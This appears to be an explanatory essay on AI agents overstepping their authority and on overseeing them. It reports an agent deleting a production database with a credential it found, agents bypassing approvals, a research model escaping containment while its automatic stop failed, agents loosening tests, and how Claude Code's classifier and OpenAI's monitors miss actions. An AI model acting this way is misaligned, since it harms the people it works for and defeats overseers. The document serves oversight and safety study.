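When an agent fails in a long business simulation, it can likewise be unclear whether it became confused or stopped trying to make money. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. According to Menon and colleagues' summary, performance varied a lot between models, and even capable ones could fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens.

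Suppose an agent has a simulated year to earn as much as it can from a vending machine. It makes $900 a month until July and $300 a month afterwards. It may have started forgetting deliveries and paying suppliers twice. Or it may be keeping the machine stocked but selling everything for only a little more than it paid, because customers have been thanking it for low prices. The bank balance would be the same in both cases. A better memory or a reminder of outstanding orders would help the first agent, but would only help the second keep selling at low prices more efficiently.

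Menon and colleagues' drift score has this problem too. A fund with 60% in the right stocks and 40% in cash scores 0.2, the same as one with 20% in the wrong stocks, though the first agent may just not have finished investing. In the harder version of their test, most of the models bought the right stocks with new money but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. The researchers count this as drift because the instructions said to use the whole budget, but it could equally be a failure to carry out a goal the agent still had. In a related test, GPT-5-mini had trouble returning to the goal at first, but did so consistently once the researchers specified that the budget included existing holdings.

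The pattern of an agent's mistakes is more informative than their number. A confused vending agent would overcharge some customers and undercharge others, while one whose goal had shifted toward pleasing customers would nearly always undercharge. The shop's developer can examine the altered tests in the same way. If the agent had lost track of its work, it should have damaged some tests that were already passing. If it changed only the failing tests, and always made them easier to pass, it was probably still good at its job but had begun trying to get the tests to pass instead of making the repair.

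## AI agents that act beyond what they were authorised to do

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its login details didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

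To do so it needed an access token, a kind of password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it could also delete databases. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could recover himself was three months old. The next morning, firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars.

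Railway turned out to have additional disaster backups. The company had restored the data by Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

### Orders, authority and access

The agent was told to do a job in staging. Its standing instructions included a rule against destructive git commands unless the user asked for them (git is a program that stores earlier versions of code). Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the wording didn't cover it, although the rule's purpose was obvious.

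The agent was authorised only to do the job. Nobody had allowed it to delete the live database or to use a token that Crane had created for another purpose. But the token gave it access to everything in the account.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, the agent misunderstood Railway's system and was not pursuing a goal of its own. The record of the agent's commands is better evidence than this explanation, which Crane calls a confession.

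Crane wrote that every Railway token could do anything. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but admitted that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have protected the database. However, Crane presumably needed a token that could manage the web addresses of his live service. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes don't restrict what a token can do within its environment, so one for the live service might still have been able to delete the database.

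### Testing agents that nothing stops

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overreach when only their own judgement restrains them. They collected 44 real cases from forums, news reports, legal documents and research papers, and turned each into a task in a simulated workplace. They made another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure, and named the full set of 286 AuthorizationBench.

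Each task has an authorisation contract with three parts:

- the instruction, which is the user's request in ordinary words;
- the completion criteria, any one of which counts as finishing the job;
- the out-of-authorisation actions, which the request did not cover.

In one task, the user asks why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right answer, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code, so it completes the task and overreaches. Claude Opus 5.5 read the full record of each run and judged whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had overreached. A person checked 100 runs and agreed with its judgement on overreach in 97.

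The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working). This gave 24 configurations and 6,864 runs, 286 per configuration. Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. Rates by configuration ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. The harness also made some difference, with GPT-5.6 Sol overreaching in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

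Agents overreached in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost exactly the overall rate, so completing the job did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority. A developer who checked only whether the job was done would have accepted 92% of the runs with overreach.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

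The researchers also compared malicious and ordinary pressure to overreach in 87 pairs of tasks. Malicious pressure came from a planted text that ordered the forbidden action or a forged document that seemed to approve it. Ordinary pressure might be a vague request, or a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Agents overreached in 17.6% of runs under malicious pressure and 23.5% under ordinary pressure. Developers have worked hard to make models resist planted instructions, which may explain the difference. The PocketOS incident involved ordinary pressure, as the agent had encountered a login that didn't work.

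Agents probably exceed their authority less often in ordinary work than Zhang and colleagues estimate. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect it to happen in one, but their tests don't support that rate because they built the tasks around situations that tempt agents to overreach. They also deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, whereas an agent without the right password can't delete a database even if it misjudges the situation. However, the judge counted only the forbidden actions listed in each contract. The researchers also limited each run to about five minutes, so their figures exclude problems that arise only after hours of work.

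They also repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, which gave 720 combinations of task and agent. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, about 47% of the combinations would have included at least one overreach:

1 − (1 − 0.192)³ ≈ 0.47

Only 24.3% did. Overreach seems to be concentrated in particular tasks, where the same agent tends to do it again. The developer of the online shop could look for such tasks by running her usual jobs several times in a copy of the shop.

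### Does asking first prevent overreach?

Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. Asking may well have helped, because the simulated user always replied and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed. But the agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limits of the agent's authority are easy to see in 500 runs and easy to miss in another 500. In the easy runs, agents ask half the time and overreach 10% of the time, whether or not they ask. In the hard runs, they ask 10% of the time and overreach 30% of the time, again whether or not they ask. The totals would be:

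| | Runs | Runs with overreach | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asked | 300 | 40 | 13.3% |
| Agent didn't ask | 700 | 160 | 22.9% |

This gap is larger than the real one, even though asking prevented nothing. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their comparison for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, and agents that asked still did better. But the adjustment can't rule out this explanation, because two tasks in the same field can differ a lot in how clear their limits are.

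The timing of the questions also makes it hard to judge whether asking prevents overreach. In 313 runs the agent both asked and overreached, and in 214 of these it asked only after its first forbidden action, too late to prevent it. But leaving these 214 runs out would make asking look more effective than it is, because an agent that overreaches in its first minute has had little chance to ask. A fair test would make the agent ask in randomly chosen runs.

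Even if asking works, the shop's developer is asleep overnight and can't answer then, whereas the simulated user answered at any hour. An agent with a question at 2 a.m. has to either guess or leave that part of the job until six.

### Act, ask or refuse

An agent can also ask the user too many questions. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests for both this and overstepping authority, using 156 short scenarios that each contain an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user wants the generated files in a Downloads folder cleaned up. Moving a picture to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do that, but deleting it permanently is more doubtful.

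Three computer science students supplied the reference answers. A majority of them chose to refuse in only one of the 156 scenarios, so the results are mainly about the choice between acting and asking. All three students agreed in only 79 scenarios, so their answers are a rough guide to what other users want.

Judged against the students' majority answers, models differed greatly in how often they wrongly acted or wrongly stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where most students would have stopped, and stopped in 19% of those where most would have acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in 20% of the first group and stopped in 29% of the second. A developer who chose GPT-5.6 Sol over Gemini would therefore get more unauthorised actions but fewer interruptions.

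The wording of the question could matter more than the choice of model. Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to ten models in five equivalent forms, for example with the options in a different order or with no options. How often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points between forms, but for GPT-OSS-20B the figure was 52.5. When a model's answers vary that much, a single test is very little guide to when it will ask.

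Every model also asked less often when it did the job with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in 4.2% of the jobs. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, the shop's developer would be unwise to rely overnight on her agent's assurance that it would check with her before deleting something.

The models did far better when they had clear rules. Pochampally gave three of them written policies that settled whether to act or ask, and their average accuracy across the two kinds of case was between 97.3% and 100%. All six times they erred, they asked a needless question. This suggests that much of the overreach in ordinary use comes from what users leave unsaid. "Ask before changing any code that handles customers' money" is a better instruction than "be careful with payments". But these tests were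 short and kept the rule visible to the model, and an agent on a long run can lose its instructions when software shortens the conversation.

### What users report

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. Most of the largest communities were devoted to coding. A language model searched the posts for complaints about how an agent had carried out a job and found 6,623 in 4,367 posts. Of these complaints, 7.5% were about agents doing work outside the task and 4.2% were about agents taking a serious step without asking. Together, these were almost ten times as common as complaints about needless asking, which made up 1.2%.

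That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 frequent users of agents, recruited through channels inside and outside their institution, nearly half of whom worked in software engineering. Each person read descriptions of five kinds of failure and reported which ones they had experienced. The failures they had experienced most were not the ones Reddit users complained about most, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

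The survey is more useful on how serious people consider each failure. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated an agent that asks needlessly at about 1.9 and an agent that bypasses a security control at about 4.2. Five of the 17 people asked about bypassed controls had experienced a bypass. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, so all these figures are rough.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from two public collections of AI failures. They searched the collections for agent product names, an agent tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, then kept cases where something went wrong between an agent and the people dealing with it. In 261 cases (38%), the agent went beyond what the user had delegated, the most common of their 12 types of failure. However, they count a broad range of systems as agents, including an image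 program that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph.

Neither study has a category for agents that ask unnecessary questions, which is unsurprising because both collected publicly reported incidents, and unnecessary questions are rarely reported. The studies also don't include a count of jobs that went well, so their data can't be used to estimate how often agents overreach per job.

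### Instructions and locks

In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had experienced a failure most often described rewriting the agent's instructions as a longer-term remedy (36% of the longer-term remedies they gave). People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions.

An instruction takes a minute to write and can cover things that no permission setting can express, such as a ban on rewriting tests to agree with broken code. Wang and colleagues regard a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. This slightly understates how well instructions work, given how closely models followed clear rules in Pochampally's tests. But even excellent obedience isn't enough when one mistake could be ruinous. Suppose an agent obeys a rule 99.9% of the time, and the rule applies five times a night. It applies 1,825 times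 in a year, so the agent breaks it about twice. The shop could survive that if the rule forbids unwanted edits, but perhaps not if it forbids deleting databases.

Limiting the agent's credentials works even if the agent has misunderstood everything, but it also blocks some legitimate work. None of these studies measured how much, though a developer can estimate it from her logs. If 5% of jobs need the live database, taking away the password delays those jobs until morning. She also has to create the narrower credentials and keep them up to date.

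Giving an agent a narrow credential does little good if it can find a broader one. When PocketOS's agent was denied access, it searched for another credential. An agent can also inherit too much access from the person it works for. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent received an engineer's elevated permissions. According to Wang and colleagues, this let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The shop's agent should have its own credentials, and the developer should keep hers on a computer the agent can't reach.

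Spending caps limit the size of a loss but don't prevent the overreach. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A $100 cap would have allowed that purchase, and a cap of $50 per purchase would allow twenty $50 purchases in a night, or $1,000. A cap on the night's total is safer, and it also stops an agent that is spending money on computing without making progress. Agents that kept running without making progress were the most common complaint on Reddit, at 15.4%. However, a job that was going well may reach the cap at 2 a.m. and lose four hours.

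An undo period holds up much less work, because the agent can carry on while the deleted data remains recoverable. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when they were deleted through its website, but PocketOS's agent used an older route that deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that route too. The company that owns the data has to pay for the extra storage and may have to wait when it needs to erase something permanently. The live service also stays down until somebody restores the data.

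The undo period has to last longer than it takes someone to notice a mistake. Forty-eight hours covers the eight hours that the shop's developer is away, but not a deletion at six on Friday evening that nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. The agent must also have no way to end the period early. Messages to customers can't be taken back, so the developer could have the software hold them until she has read them in the morning, though this would also delay urgent replies.

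## Replacing approval of every action: Claude Code's automatic checks and OpenAI's stop orders

A user who approves each action before the agent takes it can, in principle, prevent any overreach. Until August 2026, Claude Code worked this way by default, asking before it ran a command or changed a file. This safeguard fails when the user is asleep or clicks "approve" without reading.

### How people supervised Claude Code

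Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked the length of Claude Code's turns, the time it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. Most turns lasted under a minute, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users were learning to trust the agent with longer jobs.

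The company has since reported a larger figure, though for a different measure. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Much of that increase comes from removing permission requests, which counted as interruptions. But some runs are very long. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three sets of changes for review, much like the online shop's overnight arrangement.

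People also supervised differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they did so over 40% of the time. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic explains that experienced users watched for problems instead of approving each step.

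That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who reach 750 sessions may also have harder projects than people who give up after ten. Users also can't interrupt an agent while they are asleep.

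Agents had the least human supervision on the most complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Claude also judged that only 0.8% of nearly a million such actions were irreversible. If that rate held for the shop's agent, 41 of its 5,100 overnight actions would be irreversible, close to the 51 expected at the assumed rate of one in a hundred. The rate is rough, since Claude often couldn't tell a real financial trade from a simulated one. At ten seconds each, the developer would need about 14 hours to approve all 5,100 actions but only seven minutes to approve the 41. This suggests that a person should focus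 on the irreversible actions, though picking them out is difficult.

### How auto mode decides

In Anthropic's auto mode, a program makes most approval decisions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In late October, the company began extending it to most of its other Claude apps.

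Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Auto mode treats an action in one of three ways:

- It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with those the user's own settings permit.
- It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them later.
- It sends everything else to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow the action. This includes most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

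Auto mode suspends any user setting so broad that it would let the agent run whatever code it liked.

At the shop, the classifier would probably block the untested release at 3 a.m., but it would never examine an edit to the payment code or the loosened tests, because those files are inside the project. Anthropic lets such edits through because the developer can reverse them in the morning if she notices them. To protect the payment code overnight, she would need a separate permission rule, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier.

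The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the output of earlier commands, because a web page or file could contain planted instructions. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The classifier did worse at catching agents that went too far when Anthropic included everything. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

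If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine from the input it receives whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it.

The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. More than twenty rules describe what to block, including destroying data, switching off logs, skipping a required review and searching for passwords the agent wasn't given. PocketOS's agent, which was running in a different product, would have broken at least two of these rules.

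The user can approve most blocked actions. Anthropic made an exception for sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command manually. Organisations can add their own absolute bans. The platform manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set a milder rule by configuring auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

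### What the classifier misses

Auto mode runs the classifier in two stages to save time. The model first outputs a one-word verdict, erring towards blocking. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again and reasons at length before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

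The longer check removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because an agent that stopped for one in every twelve harmless actions would be exhausting to use.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far while working for Anthropic's employees. The classifier missed about nine of them, and with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes had not agreed to let it overwrite their history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

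When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface where someone could respond, it shuts down.

The two limits address different problems. Three blocks in a row usually mean that the agent keeps trying to do something forbidden or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same thing, since independent false alarms would produce three in a row only about once in 16 million attempts. Twenty blocks in a session can build up from false alarms alone. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the shop's 5,100 actions would produce about 20 blocks, so a harmless run could stop shortly before the developer woke up. The real number should be lower because most of the actions would never reach the classifier, but a run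 lasting several days could well hit the limit.

An agent that hits either limit overnight waits until morning, which is a reasonable delay if it was trying to reach the live site but an annoying one otherwise.

### A thousand people and one dangerous command

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that manual approval was worse than it looked. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

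To find out how often people catch a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

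| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to just under 90%.

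Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. People often call this approval fatigue, though part of the decline may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

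One likely reason is that the paid testers had nothing to lose. A developer who sees a command to delete her own customer database has more reason to stop than a tester in an artificial project, and she knows which database is the live one. So 13.6% is probably too low for people working on their own systems, though the trial doesn't show by how much. Even so, they would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the classifier.

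The trial also measured only what each side caught, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The low false alarm rate on employees' work suggests that Anthropic's classifier doesn't block nearly everything, but that rate was measured on different commands, and the company has since changed the classifier.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

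This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that when he works on live infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and checks each command by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because more of those sessions involve systems where a serious accident is possible.

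The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions is 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged automatic sessions is 72, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage.

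Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first. Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of Apollo's attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the classifier to the test attacks.

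The other firm, Trajectory Labs, planted hostile instructions in web pages and files. None of its attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only about one in 1,100 succeeded against the same models with no permission checks. The result therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

Anthropic designed or paid for all of this research, and it sells the product. That conflict of interest does not easily explain the trial's central result, in which the testers missed 910 dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116. The classifier is very probably safer than a person who approves requests without much thought, but it has not been shown to beat an expert who reads every command. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such an expert, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes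 changes to live systems themselves. How much this protects them depends on how carefully they review, and a developer who switches to manual approval at the end of a long day may perform more like the testers than she expects.

### Approving a plan instead of each command

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action.

A 3% rejection rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would reject 0.1%. The rate also doesn't measure how many dangers people caught, because many rejected plans were probably safe and the user just preferred another approach. The trial is much better evidence of carelessness.

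The contrast suggests that people read plans. Approving a plan takes one decision instead of hundreds and happens before any work is lost, and the plan describes the job in terms the user cares about. The shop's developer may not recognise a dangerous command among fifty routine ones, but she would probably notice a line in the plan that read "relax tests that are too strict".

But approving a plan at ten in the evening doesn't keep the agent to it, and being able to revise the plan is part of what makes an agent useful. The approved version is still worth keeping, because the developer can compare it with the changed files at six. If the plan listed three functions and the agent altered forty tests, she can start by reading the changes to the tests.

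### A veto without the means to use it

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies treat the user as the safety mechanism without giving her the authority or resources to supervise. To intervene in time, she has to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have some control over it. Passi and Singh found that the systems they observed mostly offered ways to intervene, such as a pause button or an approval request, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

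Such an account can be hard to get. In one study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two city names, but the messages contained 7,230 words and would take about half an hour to read.

Their own fieldwork was in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. In one task, an agent had to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent would have passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Approving each command would hardly have helped, because the fault was in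 the method.

The lab's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, on the flies' legs. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so he plotted both and checked whether one line rose as the other fell. If not, something had gone wrong earlier. The plot took seconds to read, although it could miss a small error, such as labels shifted by one video frame. A developer could make something similar for the shop, perhaps a single screen that lists how many tests the agent changed, how many it made easier to pass, and whether it touched any file that handles money.

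These examples come from one laboratory, so they can't show how often supervision fails, and Passi and Singh don't test their remedies. Anthropic's trial provides some of the missing evidence. Its testers, who had a veto but knew very little about the project and had no stake in it, let through nearly nine in ten dangerous commands. This supports the argument that a veto is not enough, though people who understand the system and have time to look might do better.

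The two sides agree that approving every action is a poor safeguard. Anthropic argued in February that governments shouldn't require it, because it creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but its later results support its argument. Passi and Singh want friction only where it is useful. They want the companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect, and the organisations that use them to give supervisors time, training and authority. They also want independent review after failures.

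Auto mode does the first half of this by leaving people fewer requests to read, but it may also leave them less prepared to judge the ones that remain. Passi and Singh warn that a reliable agent is harder to supervise than an unreliable one because its user stops expecting mistakes. When Claude Code falls back to manual approval after twenty blocks, the run's hardest decisions go to someone who has not been following the work. That person is also, in Kunsman's words, "still responsible for what happens."

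### An automatic stop that failed

If an agent's whole run has gone wrong, blocking a single action may not be enough, and somebody has to stop the agent. OpenAI learned in 2026 that the attempt to stop it can fail even when the alarm works.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes new monitoring for the company's most capable models. OpenAI had just paused some training for two weeks after its agents were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to larger programs that examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, never reads the agent's reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the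 computing cost of what it monitors.

OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work. This is a sensible default for a principal who may be slow to understand an alert, because the work pauses if she is still unsure when the time runs out.

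On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

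OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume after validating its fixes and making further attempts to break its own protections. It also decided to abandon the research model's training run and start a new one. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient.

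A model working at the pace of the shop's agent, ten actions a minute, could take 1,680 actions in the 168 minutes between the start of the trouble and the end of the run. It would take 1,500 of them after a person had acknowledged the alert, so better detection could have prevented at most the other 180.

### How Control Room halts a job

By November OpenAI had built a central system to stop research jobs, which it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

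1. A monitor identifies a job that should stop and sends its number to Control Room.
2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. It finds that the job doesn't, and refuses.

The whole process takes at most 35 seconds. This delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of looking them up at every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

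Control Room stops a job by withdrawing something the job needs to continue, so the model doesn't have to read the order or agree to it. By contrast, OpenClaw passed Summer Yue's "stop" to the model as ordinary conversation, and Polk's letter recalling Trist could work only if Trist chose to obey it.

OpenAI chose to refuse every request whenever Control Room itself is down, so one faulty server could halt all of the company's frontier research. That would be expensive but do little harm, since a training job can usually wait. The same choice would be wrong for an agent in the middle of a database change, which, like a spacecraft, needs a safe state to stop in.

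OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the system as part of a wider set of protections for research, internal use and public release. Frontier models now train without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to the rest. OpenAI's public services have separate ways of shutting a model down.

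With a working 35-second stop, the September run could have ended less than 19 minutes after the trouble began. At ten actions a minute, that is about 186 actions instead of 1,680. Only six of those would occur during the 35 seconds, so an instant stop would barely change the total. Nearly all the remaining delay is the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. Under the August targets, detection and diagnosis could still take an hour.

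The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself, and what happened in September shows that a stop system can fail when it is needed. The shop's developer could easily test hers. One evening a week, before bed, she could start a harmless job, use her phone to order it to stop, and count how many more actions the agent takes.

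## Calculating how much discretion to give and how often to check

A developer who can stop her agent within seconds still has to decide what it may do and when to check its work. Economists have a formula for how much discretion to give, and she can derive one for the time between checks with a little calculus. She can only guess some of the inputs, but working through the formulas shows which guesses matter.

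### Where to set the cap

Bengt Holmström analysed the basic problem in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). A principal delegates a decision to an agent who can see the situation when she can't. She can't pay the agent for choosing well, so she can only decide in advance which actions to permit. Ball and Gao explain in *Benefiting from Bias* (2023) that she needs to give the agent discretion to benefit from its information, but the agent can then use that discretion to favour its own interests.

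Suppose the online shop's agent has to decide how much of an old program to rewrite. The right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can work it out by reading the code, but the developer is asleep. Her loss is the square of the gap between the share the agent rewrites and the right share, so doubling the gap quadruples her loss. The agent is biased toward rewriting and always prefers a share that is higher than the right one by *b*, say 0.2.

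*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) sets out the solution to this standard case. The developer should let the agent choose any share up to a cap of 1 − *b*, which is 0.8 here. If the right share is 0.3, the agent rewrites 0.5 and she loses 0.04. If the right share is 0.9, the agent would like to rewrite everything, but the cap limits it to 0.8 and she loses 0.01.

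The agent gets its own way whenever the right share is below 1 − 2*b*, and each time she loses *b*². Above that point the agent always stops at the cap, which is never more than *b* away from the right share. Averaging over all situations gives

expected loss = *b*²(1 − 2*b*) + (2/3)*b*³ = *b*² − (4/3)*b*³

For *b* = 0.2, this loss is about 0.029. Her loss would be 0.040 under full discretion and 0.083 under a fixed order to rewrite half the program.

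| Agent's bias, *b* | Fixed order | Full discretion | Cap at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

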